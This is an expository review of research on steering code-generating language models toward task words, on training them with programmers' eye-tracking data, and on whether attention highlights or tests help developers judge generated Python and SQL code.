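A programming prompt can include a description, code such as the function's header, and test cases. Tian and Zhang varied which of these parts they amplified. In one condition, they amplified only the words that programmers in Kou and colleagues' study had marked. They tuned the amplification strength separately for each condition and averaged the gains over the six models.

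| Text amplified | Gain in Pass@1 on HumanEval |
|---|---|
| Words marked by programmers | 3.66 points |
| Whole description | 5.48 points |
| Description and test cases | 5.11 points |
| Description and code | 4.87 points |
| Description, code and test cases | 4.76 points |

The marked words also came last on HumanEval+, MBPP and MBPP+. On MBPP+, they added 2.11 points, while the whole description added 3.22. The difference on HumanEval amounts to about three tasks per model, and Tian and Zhang don't say how much it might vary by chance. The same ranking on all four collections makes chance a less likely explanation, but two of them reuse tasks from the other two, with stricter tests.

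Tian and Zhang offer two explanations but test neither. One is that a model needs different words at different steps, so amplifying a short, fixed list can draw attention away from the words it needs. For example, when the model writes the value to return for a list without even numbers, it needs "zero" and "none", and amplifying "largest" may interfere. Amplifying the whole description at least includes the words needed at the current step. Tian and Zhang suggest that a language model could pick the relevant words for each step.

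Their other explanation is that tokens with little meaning, such as separators and spaces, give a model signals it needs to write well-formed code. Strengthening only the informative words may upset the balance between those words and these tokens. Dangal and Shakya found no consistent benefit from raising the weights on small words and punctuation, which gives little support to the idea that such tokens need strengthening.

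The way the method works suggests another reason. As with word replacement, a model can sometimes compensate for a few missing words. The two runs then produce similar logits, so there is little difference to amplify. Masking the whole description removes most of the clues the model uses to compensate, so the difference between the runs contains more information about the task.

The models did better when everything in the description was amplified than when only the programmers' marked words were, even though amplifying everything should have raised attention overlap less, if at all. This counts against the simple idea that a model does better the closer its attention comes to a programmer's. The programmers marked words that determine what the finished function does, and these may not be the words a model needs to predict the next token. Similarly, in Shi and colleagues' SQL experiments,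 a large rise in overlap with experts' words brought only a small gain in accuracy.

The marked words may still matter. They make up about a third of an average MBPP description and a smaller share of a HumanEval one, yet amplifying them produced about two thirds of the gain from amplifying the whole description. They may be more useful than other words, or any third of the description might have worked as well. Amplifying the same number of unmarked words would distinguish between these possibilities, but Tian and Zhang did not run that control. They also didn't measure attention overlap before and after steering, so it is an assumption that steering changed the overlap.

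The six models date from 2022 to 2024. Steering the same models after a failed test added an average of only 1.6 points on BigCodeBench and 1.9 on LiveCodeBench, the harder collections. Tian and Zhang attribute the small gains to the models' limited ability, since steering helps only when a model could have solved the task but missed part of the prompt. If so, a stronger model might gain more on hard tasks. Testing the marked words on current models would require new labels, because the existing ones cover only HumanEval and MBPP, which those models have almost solved.

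### Training on programmers' gaze

Steering changes how a finished model writes, but researchers have also tried to change the model itself by training it on recordings of where programmers look. Six such projects come from a group around Kevin Leach and Yu Huang at Vanderbilt University. All six use data on where programmers look in source code, so they can't show what happens when a model learns to read task descriptions as developers do.

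*EyeTrans* (2024) was the first to build programmers' gaze into a transformer that summarises code. *Enhancing Code LLM Training with Programmer Attention* (2025) rewards a small model, CodeT5, for following patterns in gaze data. *EYEMULATOR* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) weights the training data by what programmers look at, while *EyeLayer* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a module to the model instead. *ScanCoder* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces most of the gaze recordings with a simulation of how people read. *CogAdapt* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) combines gaze with recordings of brain activity.

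| Method | What changes in training | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| *EyeTrans* | The transformer receives gaze data together with the code | Up to 6.39% on summaries |
| *Enhancing Code LLM Training with Programmer Attention* | A reward reflects gaze patterns | 7.16 CodeBLEU points on summaries |
| *EYEMULATOR* | Mistakes on often-viewed kinds of code cost more | Up to 34 CodeBLEU points on translation |
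| *EyeLayer* | An added module learns where programmers look and adjusts the model's representations there | 1.2 to 2.0 BLEU points on summaries, for four Llama and Qwen models |
| *ScanCoder* | Simulated reading paths set the weight of each token | 39% on code completion, 22% on summaries |
| *CogAdapt* | Gaze and brain activity weight the examples and tokens, and each task updates only a few layers | 10.9 and 6.3 points of Pass@1 on LiveCodeBench |

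These gains are measured on different scales, so their sizes aren't comparable. They also vary by task. The reward for CodeT5 raised its score for summarizing code but slightly lowered its CodeBLEU scores for completing and translating code.

When a model trained with gaze data outperforms one trained without it, the gaze data may not be the cause, because each method also changes other things, such as the loss or the number of parameters. The most informative comparison keeps the method but replaces the gaze data with random or shuffled values. The EyeMulator paper includes a control of this kind.

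### EyeMulator and random weights

EyeMulator uses recordings of 27 programmers reading and writing about Java code. For each kind of code element, such as a loop or a variable declaration, the researchers calculated how often programmers looked at it when it was on the screen. They then trained models to predict code and gave each token the weight

$$w_j = 1 + \frac{1}{\log(\text{frequency} + 2)} + \text{gaze score}.$$

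The gaze score for loops is about 0.62. If loops occur 98 times, the middle term is 1/4.6, or 0.22, and the total weight for a loop is 1.84. An equally common construct with a gaze score of 0.20 has a total weight of 1.42, so a mistake on the loop is penalised about 1.3 times as heavily. The middle term gives more weight to rare constructs and doesn't depend on gaze. A second part of the training rewards the model for giving higher probabilities to tokens on a simulated reading path than to other tokens.

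The weights apply to tokens that the model learns to predict. They encourage it to predict loops correctly, but don't directly make it rely more on loops in the text it has already read.

The researchers tested three models in the conference version. In a revised preprint, *EYEMULATOR* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), they tested six models on three tasks, each with a small and a large training set. Scores improved in all 36 combinations of model, task and training set size, but this is less remarkable because they tried training settings over several runs and reported the best one that passed their quality checks.

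The preprint compares random weights with the full method and two reduced versions of it, but not with ordinary training. The table adds the ordinary models' scores from the same runs and the share of the total gain that random weights achieved.

| Model and task | Ordinary training | Random weights | Gaze weights | Share of gain with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2, completion | 81.9 | 84.4 | 85.1 | 76% |
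| DeepSeek-Coder, translation | 24.1 | 52.4 | 65.7 | 68% |
| DeepSeek-Coder, summaries | 22.8 | 30.2 | 33.9 | 67% |
| StarCoder, translation | 21.1 | 51.7 | 65.0 | 70% |
| StarCoder, summaries | 29.1 | 31.1 | 33.4 | 47% |

Random weights contain no information about where programmers look, so about half to three quarters of each gain must come from something else. The rest may come from gaze or from the preference for rare constructs, which random weights also remove. Swapping the gaze scores between kinds of code, for example by giving comments the score that loops had, would keep that preference and isolate the effect of gaze.

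The researchers also tried removing either the gaze scores or the component based on rarity and reading order. In four of the five comparisons, random weights did at least as well as both reduced versions. They conclude that the components complement each other. That may be so, but it is odd for one component of a useful signal to do no better than random weights.

The large gains in translation also depend on weak baselines. In the conference version, StarCoder's score for translating Java into C# rises from 21.1 with ordinary training to 65.0. In the revised preprint, it rises from 58.3 to 61.4. The versions differ in how the models are trained and how much partial matches count, but the final scores are similar. Most of the 44-point gain seems to have disappeared because ordinary training worked better in the newer experiments.

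Similar caution applies to the preprint's near-perfect scores for code completion, where four of the six models exceed 99 per cent with the large training set. The scoring formula counts an answer as an exact match if it contains the reference or if the reference contains it. Taken literally, the formula would count a single bracket as a match for any reference with a bracket in it. The researchers checked outputs for quality, which probably removed such extreme cases, but the measure is still more lenient than a true exact match.

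There is also little sign that the training changed the models' attention. The researchers measured how widely Llama-3.2's self-attention weights were spread, using 24 examples per task, and found that the spread changed by less than 0.01 per cent on all three tasks. This doesn't rule out a shift towards the code that programmers look at, because weight could have moved from one token to another without changing the spread. By contrast, *ScanCoder* reports that its training increased the model's focus on important tokens 2.5 times.

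### Newer methods and larger models

*EyeLayer* trained an added module on 625 gaze samples, alongside about 16,500 ordinary code-summary pairs. For each piece of code, the module predicts up to three regions where programmers would concentrate and adjusts the model's representations there. The paper compared this with ordinary training without the module and had no control with random gaze, so the improvement could come from the extra parameters. Training the module without gaze data would have tested this.

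Another of their experiments suggests that the benefit of gaze data depends heavily on the module's design. Adding the more flexible three-region module raised Llama-3.2-1B's BLEU score from 14.31 to 16.18. When they limited the module to a single region but still trained it on gaze, the model scored 14.30 or 14.63, depending on where they inserted the module.

*ScanCoder* addresses the shortage of recordings by using a small amount of eye-tracking data to simulate human reading paths. In training, it gives tokens more weight according to their importance and their order on the path. The reading patterns came from C++, and the models improved on tasks in Java. This could be because reading habits carry over between languages, or because much of the benefit comes from weighting tokens unevenly, as the random weights in EyeMulator suggest. The published abstract mentions no comparison with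 random paths.

*CogAdapt* is the closest of the six to the Python experiments, because it tests whether models write working programs from task descriptions. The gaze and brain recordings come from 37 people reading 32 Java programs. The researchers used these recordings to give more weight to certain training tasks and to certain tokens in the reference solutions. For each task, they also updated only about six of the model's 47 or 48 layers. The models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and GLM-4.7-Flash, are much larger than those in the other gaze experiments.

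| Pass@1 | Qwen, LiveCodeBench | Qwen, BigCodeBench | GLM, LiveCodeBench | GLM, BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning of all layers | 18.9% | 36.4% | 17.7% | 28.6% |
| All layers, with human weights | 20.0% | 34.6% | 20.0% | 30.9% |
| Selected layers, no human data | 24.0% | 36.4% | 22.3% | 28.2% |
| Full method without gaze | 28.6% | 37.7% | 21.7% | 30.0% |
| Full method | 29.7% | 37.7% | 24.0% | 31.8% |

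Gaze contributes little to Qwen's 10.9-point gain on LiveCodeBench. Removing it lowers the score by 1.1 points, or two of the 175 test tasks. The largest loss in the last two rows is 2.3 points, or four tasks. Each figure comes from a single run, and when the researchers trained six random layers instead, the scores from their three attempts had a standard deviation of up to 1.5 points. So the effect of gaze could be zero or a few points.

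The first two rows both train every layer, so comparing them isolates the effect of the combined weights from gaze and brain activity. The weights raised Pass@1 in three of the four columns and lowered it in the other, for an average gain of about one point. Again, testing a shuffled version of the weights would show whether even this gain depends on the human data.

Fine-tuning fewer layers accounts for more of the improvement on LiveCodeBench, but it may help only by limiting the harm that fine-tuning does. The comparison doesn't include the models before fine-tuning, so it can't show whether ordinary fine-tuning on 534 solutions made these already capable models worse. If it did, a method that changes fewer layers would look better simply because it preserves more of their existing ability.

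Token weights of this kind would not easily make a model rely on the words in a task description that developers attend to. The weights change how strongly a model learns to write each token, but a model that solves a programming task reads the description and writes only the code. Giving "even" more weight in the training loss would teach the model to produce the word "even" in descriptions. To make its code depend more on the word, training would have to reward the model for changing the program correctly when "even" becomes "odd".

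## What a mismatch means for trusting the code

A tool could highlight the words a model relied on and let developers decide whether to trust its code. Kou and colleagues tried this with 22 computer science students, who averaged 5.6 years of programming experience. The students read eight task descriptions and the function CodeGen had written for each. They then saw three copies of each description, in random order. Each copy highlighted the ten tokens that scored highest under a different method of computing attention, and the copies were not labeled with the methods' names.

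| Average agreement on a scale from 1 to 7 | SHAP | Input times gradient | Self-attention weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The highlights match my own attention | 5.13 | 4.59 | 3.62 |
| I want to see them when I work with such a model | 5.04 | 4.56 | 3.48 |

The students also thought that SHAP explained best why the code was right or wrong. It scored 0.59 points higher than gradients on this question and 1.26 higher than self-attention weights. (The paper is inconsistent about whether those weights came from the last layer or from all layers.)

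Yet SHAP's top ten tokens for CodeGen matched the programmers' labels hardly better than random words would, and less well than the gradient method's did. The students saw only eight of the 1,138 tasks, so SHAP may have matched the labels better on those eight than it did overall. The students may also have cared about different words than the two labellers did. Ten highlighted tokens cover about half of a typical one-sentence description, so almost any selection includes several words that look important.

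The ratings measure how plausible these students found the highlights, not how faithful the highlights were. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) surveyed practitioners on whether SHAP highlights would help them accept, modify or reject a model's output. Their answers are also opinions about the highlights, and the highlights might not improve their decisions.

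After seeing the highlights, 14 of the 22 students still said they didn't trust the model. Their distrust was reasonable, because CodeGen solves only about a quarter of such tasks. The study had no group without highlights, so we don't know whether the highlights changed anyone's trust. Some students asked for other kinds of explanation, such as the model's reasons, the reference code it drew on, or a link from each part of the description to the code it produced.

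People can also value an explanation that disagrees with their own reasoning. *Enabling Global, Human-Centered Explanations for LLMs* (2025) compared the parts of the input that influenced a model's output with those that people chose. The overlap, defined as the number of shared items divided by the number of distinct items across both lists, was 0.074 for code completion and 0.306 for writing tests. Two lists of seven items that share one would score 0.077. Even so, 89 per cent of the practitioners agreed that the explanations could be useful for fine-tuning models.

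### Help with faulty SQL

Ratings don't show whether an explanation helps people find mistakes. *An Empirical Study of Model Errors and User Error Discovery and Repair* (Ning, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) first reported an experiment that tested this for SQL, using tools that explain the query instead of highlighting words in the question. The 26 participants ranged from novices to experienced SQL users. Each had 45 minutes to repair as many faulty queries as possible, and they completed 22 on average. The system randomly assigned each query one of four kinds of support.

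| Support | Repaired correctly | Average time for correct repairs | Ranked most useful by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct editing only | 55% | 110 seconds | 7 people |
| Step-by-step explanation, with partial results | 56% | 111 seconds | 13 people |
| Diagram of the query | 60% | 116 seconds | 5 people |
| Chatbot | 53% | 129 seconds | 1 person |

Neither accuracy (p = 0.82) nor time (p = 0.52) differed significantly. Half of the participants ranked the step-by-step explanation first, but it raised accuracy by only one point. The tools slowed people down on easy queries, where correct repairs took 32 seconds with direct editing and 96 with the chatbot.

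With about 140 queries per condition, the experiment could have missed a real gain of ten points. Ning and colleagues also counted a query as direct editing if the participant ignored the tool. Experts used the step-by-step explanation for 53 per cent of the queries where it was available, and novices for 86 per cent, so the direct-editing group probably contained more of the experts' work. That would make the tools look worse.

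All of the queries were wrong, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether people can tell a correct query from a wrong one. Ning and colleagues propose a tool that would let users see and correct the model's attention, but they didn't test one.

### Judging generated code

Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, tested highlights on the generated code rather than the task description. They gave 30 programmers three short, faulty Python programs written by OpenAI's Codex and ten minutes to fix each. One version highlighted tokens that the model had given a low probability. Another highlighted tokens that most people in an earlier group had changed when they fixed the same program.

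| | No highlights | Low-probability tokens | Tokens that others had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Average time | 9.3 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Ran out of time | 70% | 70% | 44% |

People were significantly faster with highlights based on earlier edits than with highlights based on probability, but the differences in accuracy were not significant. They mostly ignored the probability highlights, keeping 74 per cent of the low-probability tokens when these were highlighted and 77 per cent when they were not. The highlights based on edits were close to a best case, because they came from people who had already repaired the same code.

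Low probability is also a weak sign of a mistake. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) found that average token probability differed by only 0.007 to 0.012 between programs that passed the stricter version of HumanEval and programs that failed it. On BigCodeBench, some models' confidence was higher for programs that failed than for programs that passed.

Programmers often misjudge even a single line of generated code. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) gave 86 Python programmers functions from HumanEval that were known to be correct, each with a model-written assertion. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a condition doesn't hold, here a condition on the function's result. Half of the assertions were wrong. The programmers recognised 74 per cent of the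 correct assertions but only 49 per cent of the wrong ones, and their confidence was the same for both, about 4 out of 5.

They accepted 74 per cent of the correct assertions and 51 per cent of the wrong ones. If they had seen equal numbers of each, about 59 per cent of the assertions they accepted would have been correct, compared with 50 per cent if they had guessed.

In the hardest example, a function returns the elements two lists share, without duplicates. For the lists 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4, the right result is a single 1, but the wrong assertion had two 1s. Only 10 per cent of the programmers who saw it noticed the mistake.

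Some assertions came with an explanatory comment, but on average the comments didn't help. When a comment left out one of the assertion's conditions, programmers were less accurate than with an exact comment and more confident than with no comment (4.25 against 3.99 out of 5). An incomplete explanation can therefore make people more confident in a judgement without improving it. Highlights that omit a condition might have a similar effect, though no one appears to have tested this.

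In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), software engineers reported more trust in an AI reviewer when it gave fuller explanations. But their trust didn't correlate with whether they followed its advice, and they rejected more of its recommendations when the explanations were most elaborate.

### Three explanations for a mismatch

If the highlights for a function leave out words that any developer would mark, there are at least three possible reasons, and how much to trust the code depends on the reason.

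| Reason for the mismatch | Evidence for it | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The model relies on shallow cues | Changing a decisive word doesn't change what the program does | Trust the model less, especially on unusual tasks |
| The model reaches correct code by another route | The program handles the overlooked condition correctly, however the description words it | The mismatch is harmless as long as that route works |
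| The scores are noisy | The highlights change between runs or between scoring methods | Nothing follows |

A model relies on shallow cues if it recognises "largest even number" as a familiar exercise and writes the usual solution without using the rest of the sentence. To check this, a researcher could change "or zero if there is none" to "or minus one if there is none". If the program still returned 0 for the list 3, 5, that would show that the model ignored the change. A conclusion about the model would require many tasks, because one such failure concerns only one phrase. The sharp drop in success on altered BigCodeBench tasks and the higher overlap on solved SQL questions and repaired bugs both fit a reliance on shallow cues, but task difficulty could also produce both results.

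The model may instead get the same information from somewhere else. If the function is called `largest_even_or_zero`, the model can handle the special case without the final phrase. It may also return 0 because programmers often do. Either way, "none" gets a low score although the program is right. A researcher could support this explanation by removing both the phrase and the hint in the function's name, and showing that the special case now fails. The mismatch is harmless only while the other source agrees with the description. If someone changes "zero" to "minus one" in the description and forgets to rename the function, the model may follow the name and return 0.

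Noise is the easiest of the three to check. The researcher can recompute the scores from the unchanged description, or use another method, and see whether the same words score highest. GPT-4's word-replacement scores on the Python tasks might well fail this check. The developers' marks need checking too, because a word that one developer marks and another skips is poor evidence that the model is wrong.

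Several of these explanations can apply at once. A model could ignore one phrase and infer another from the function's name, while the score for a third is misleading. The average overlap across a benchmark doesn't show which explanations apply to a particular function, so it isn't a reason to trust or distrust that function.

### When the highlights look right

The opposite mistake is to trust code because the model seems to have relied on the right words. Here is a program for the same description:

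```python
def largest_even(numbers):
    if not numbers:
        return 0
    return max(x for x in numbers if x % 2 == 0)
```

The model used every important part of the sentence. Without "even", the last line would have no filter, and without "or zero if there is none", the check at the top would probably disappear. A perfectly faithful method would therefore highlight exactly the words a developer would mark. But the check tests for an empty list instead of a list with no even numbers, so the program crashes on the list 3, 5.

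In the most common kind of CodeGen and GPT-4 error that attention scores could help explain, the model relied on the right word in the task description but turned it into the wrong code. Highlights show at most that a word affected the code, and the code may still be wrong.

Highlights that look plausible may also make a reviewer less careful. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites experiments with decision aids in which explanations made people rely more on AI whether or not it was right. Making people work on the problem before they saw the AI's answer reduced this overreliance, but took more effort. A reviewer could do the same by marking the important words in the task description, or writing down a few expected results, before looking at the highlights.

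### A reviewer's case

Now suppose the highlights cover "largest", "even", "number" and "list", but nothing in "or zero if there is none". The reviewer doesn't know why. The obvious response is to run the function on a list with no even number:

```python
assert largest_even([3, 5]) == 0
```

These three function bodies could all come with the same highlights:

```python
# A
return max(x for x in numbers if x % 2 == 0)

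# B
return max((x for x in numbers if x % 2 == 0), default=0)

# C
best = 0
for x in numbers:
    if x % 2 == 0 and x > best:
        best = x
return best
```

| List | Right answer | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 8, 11 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 3, 5 | 0 | error | 0 | 0 |
| −4, −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 | 0 |

In A, the model missed the condition, so the code doesn't handle it and replacing the phrase changes nothing. In B, the model may have added `default=0` because it usually does, so replacing the phrase again changes nothing, but the code is correct. Rejecting the function because of the highlights would be right in A but would discard correct code in B.

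The test separates A from B, but passing it isn't enough reason to accept code. C starts from 0 and looks for something larger, which happens to give the right answer for 3, 5 but fails when all the even numbers are negative. The highlights didn't reveal that problem, since "largest" was among the highlighted words.

A missed phrase may reveal little about whether a program is correct. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80 of every 100 programs are correct, and that the highlights miss an important phrase for half of the correct programs and 60 per cent of the wrong ones. The reviewer would then see a missed phrase for 40 correct programs and 12 wrong ones. Of those 52 programs, 77 per cent are correct, which is only slightly below the 80 per cent for all programs.

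A test can change the odds much more. Any program that fails on the list 3, 5 is wrong. If the test exposes half of the wrong programs, 80 correct and 10 wrong ones pass, so a pass raises the chance of correctness from 80 to 89 per cent. The real rates for highlights are unknown for the Python tasks, because Kou and colleagues looked for missed words only in wrong solutions.

The test also takes less computation than scoring the description by word replacement, which requires the model to write the function again for each of the fourteen words. The test runs the existing function once. A reviewer who reads the sentence carefully would try 3, 5 anyway. Highlights might be more useful for a long bug report, where they could help a reviewer choose which of many conditions to test first.

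### Tests as grounds for trust

In a survey for *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 89.8 per cent of respondents said they always or often verified generated code. Manual review was more common (78.1 per cent) than automated tests (46.0 per cent).

There is some direct evidence that tests improve people's judgement. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*, gave 15 participants five candidate programs for each task, four of them wrong, and asked which one, if any, was correct. The study compared three assistants. The first only listed the programs. The second began by showing two tests and asking whether each expected result was right, then removed the programs that were inconsistent with the answers. The third asked participants to supply the expected results themselves.

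| | Programs only | Confirm or reject tests | Supply the expected results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged correctly | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Reported mental load, out of 100 | 45 | 28 | 30 |

The rise from 40 to 84 per cent was significant, but the rise to 64 was not. The tests helped partly by leaving fewer programs to choose from, but that can't account for much of the gain, since guessing among three or four programs instead of five would raise the chance of being right only from 20 per cent to between 25 and 33. The researchers also picked tests that exposed at least one of the wrong programs, and a developer's own tests may do so less often.

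A larger simulation used the correct solution to each task, instead of a person, to confirm or reject tests. After one test was confirmed or rejected, GPT-4's Pass@1 rose from 67 to 82 per cent on MBPP and from 61 to 76 per cent on HumanEval. Real developers would gain less, because they sometimes answer wrongly.

One task in the experiment was to find the smallest whole number, starting from 0, that is missing from a sorted list. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. Everyone who was shown this answer confirmed it, but half of those who had to work it out themselves said 3. A wrong expected result is worse than no test because it makes the assistant discard the correct program.

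People may find it easier to check a result for one input than a general rule. When the model's tests contained wrong results, all the participants who had to confirm or reject them noticed, but the programmers in the assertion experiment missed about half of the wrong assertions. The experiments used different people and tasks, so the comparison is rough. However, when ten other developers thought aloud about assertions, they used a specific counterexample in 18 of the 29 cases where they judged an assertion to be incorrect. When they relied on intuition, they were wrong in 7 of 12 cases.

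A model that overlooked "or zero if there is none" when it wrote the function may overlook it again when it writes the tests, and so fail to test a list without even numbers. Its tests can still catch other errors. *Between the Commits* (2026) examined a program written entirely by AI, in which 14.3 per cent of the checked events introduced an error. Tests from the same AI process caught those errors before they entered the project's history.

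Asking another model to review the code doesn't remove the risk either. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025), 37 per cent of the cases in which a model wrongly approved a function occurred because it missed faulty behaviour. In one example, the code lacked a check for null values that the description explicitly required.

A program can pass every available test and still be wrong. One of the programs that Vasconcelos and colleagues used was meant to convert numbers to base 7, but it added an extra "0" to every result. The highlights based on earlier edits marked that "0", and deleting it made the program pass all the tests, but it still failed on one special case that the tests didn't cover. Eight of the 30 participants submitted a version with this mistake. The mistake was about as common without highlights (2 of 11 people) as with the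 "0" highlighted (3 of 9), but those who made it with the "0" highlighted submitted their code sooner, after 6.8 minutes on average instead of 7.5.
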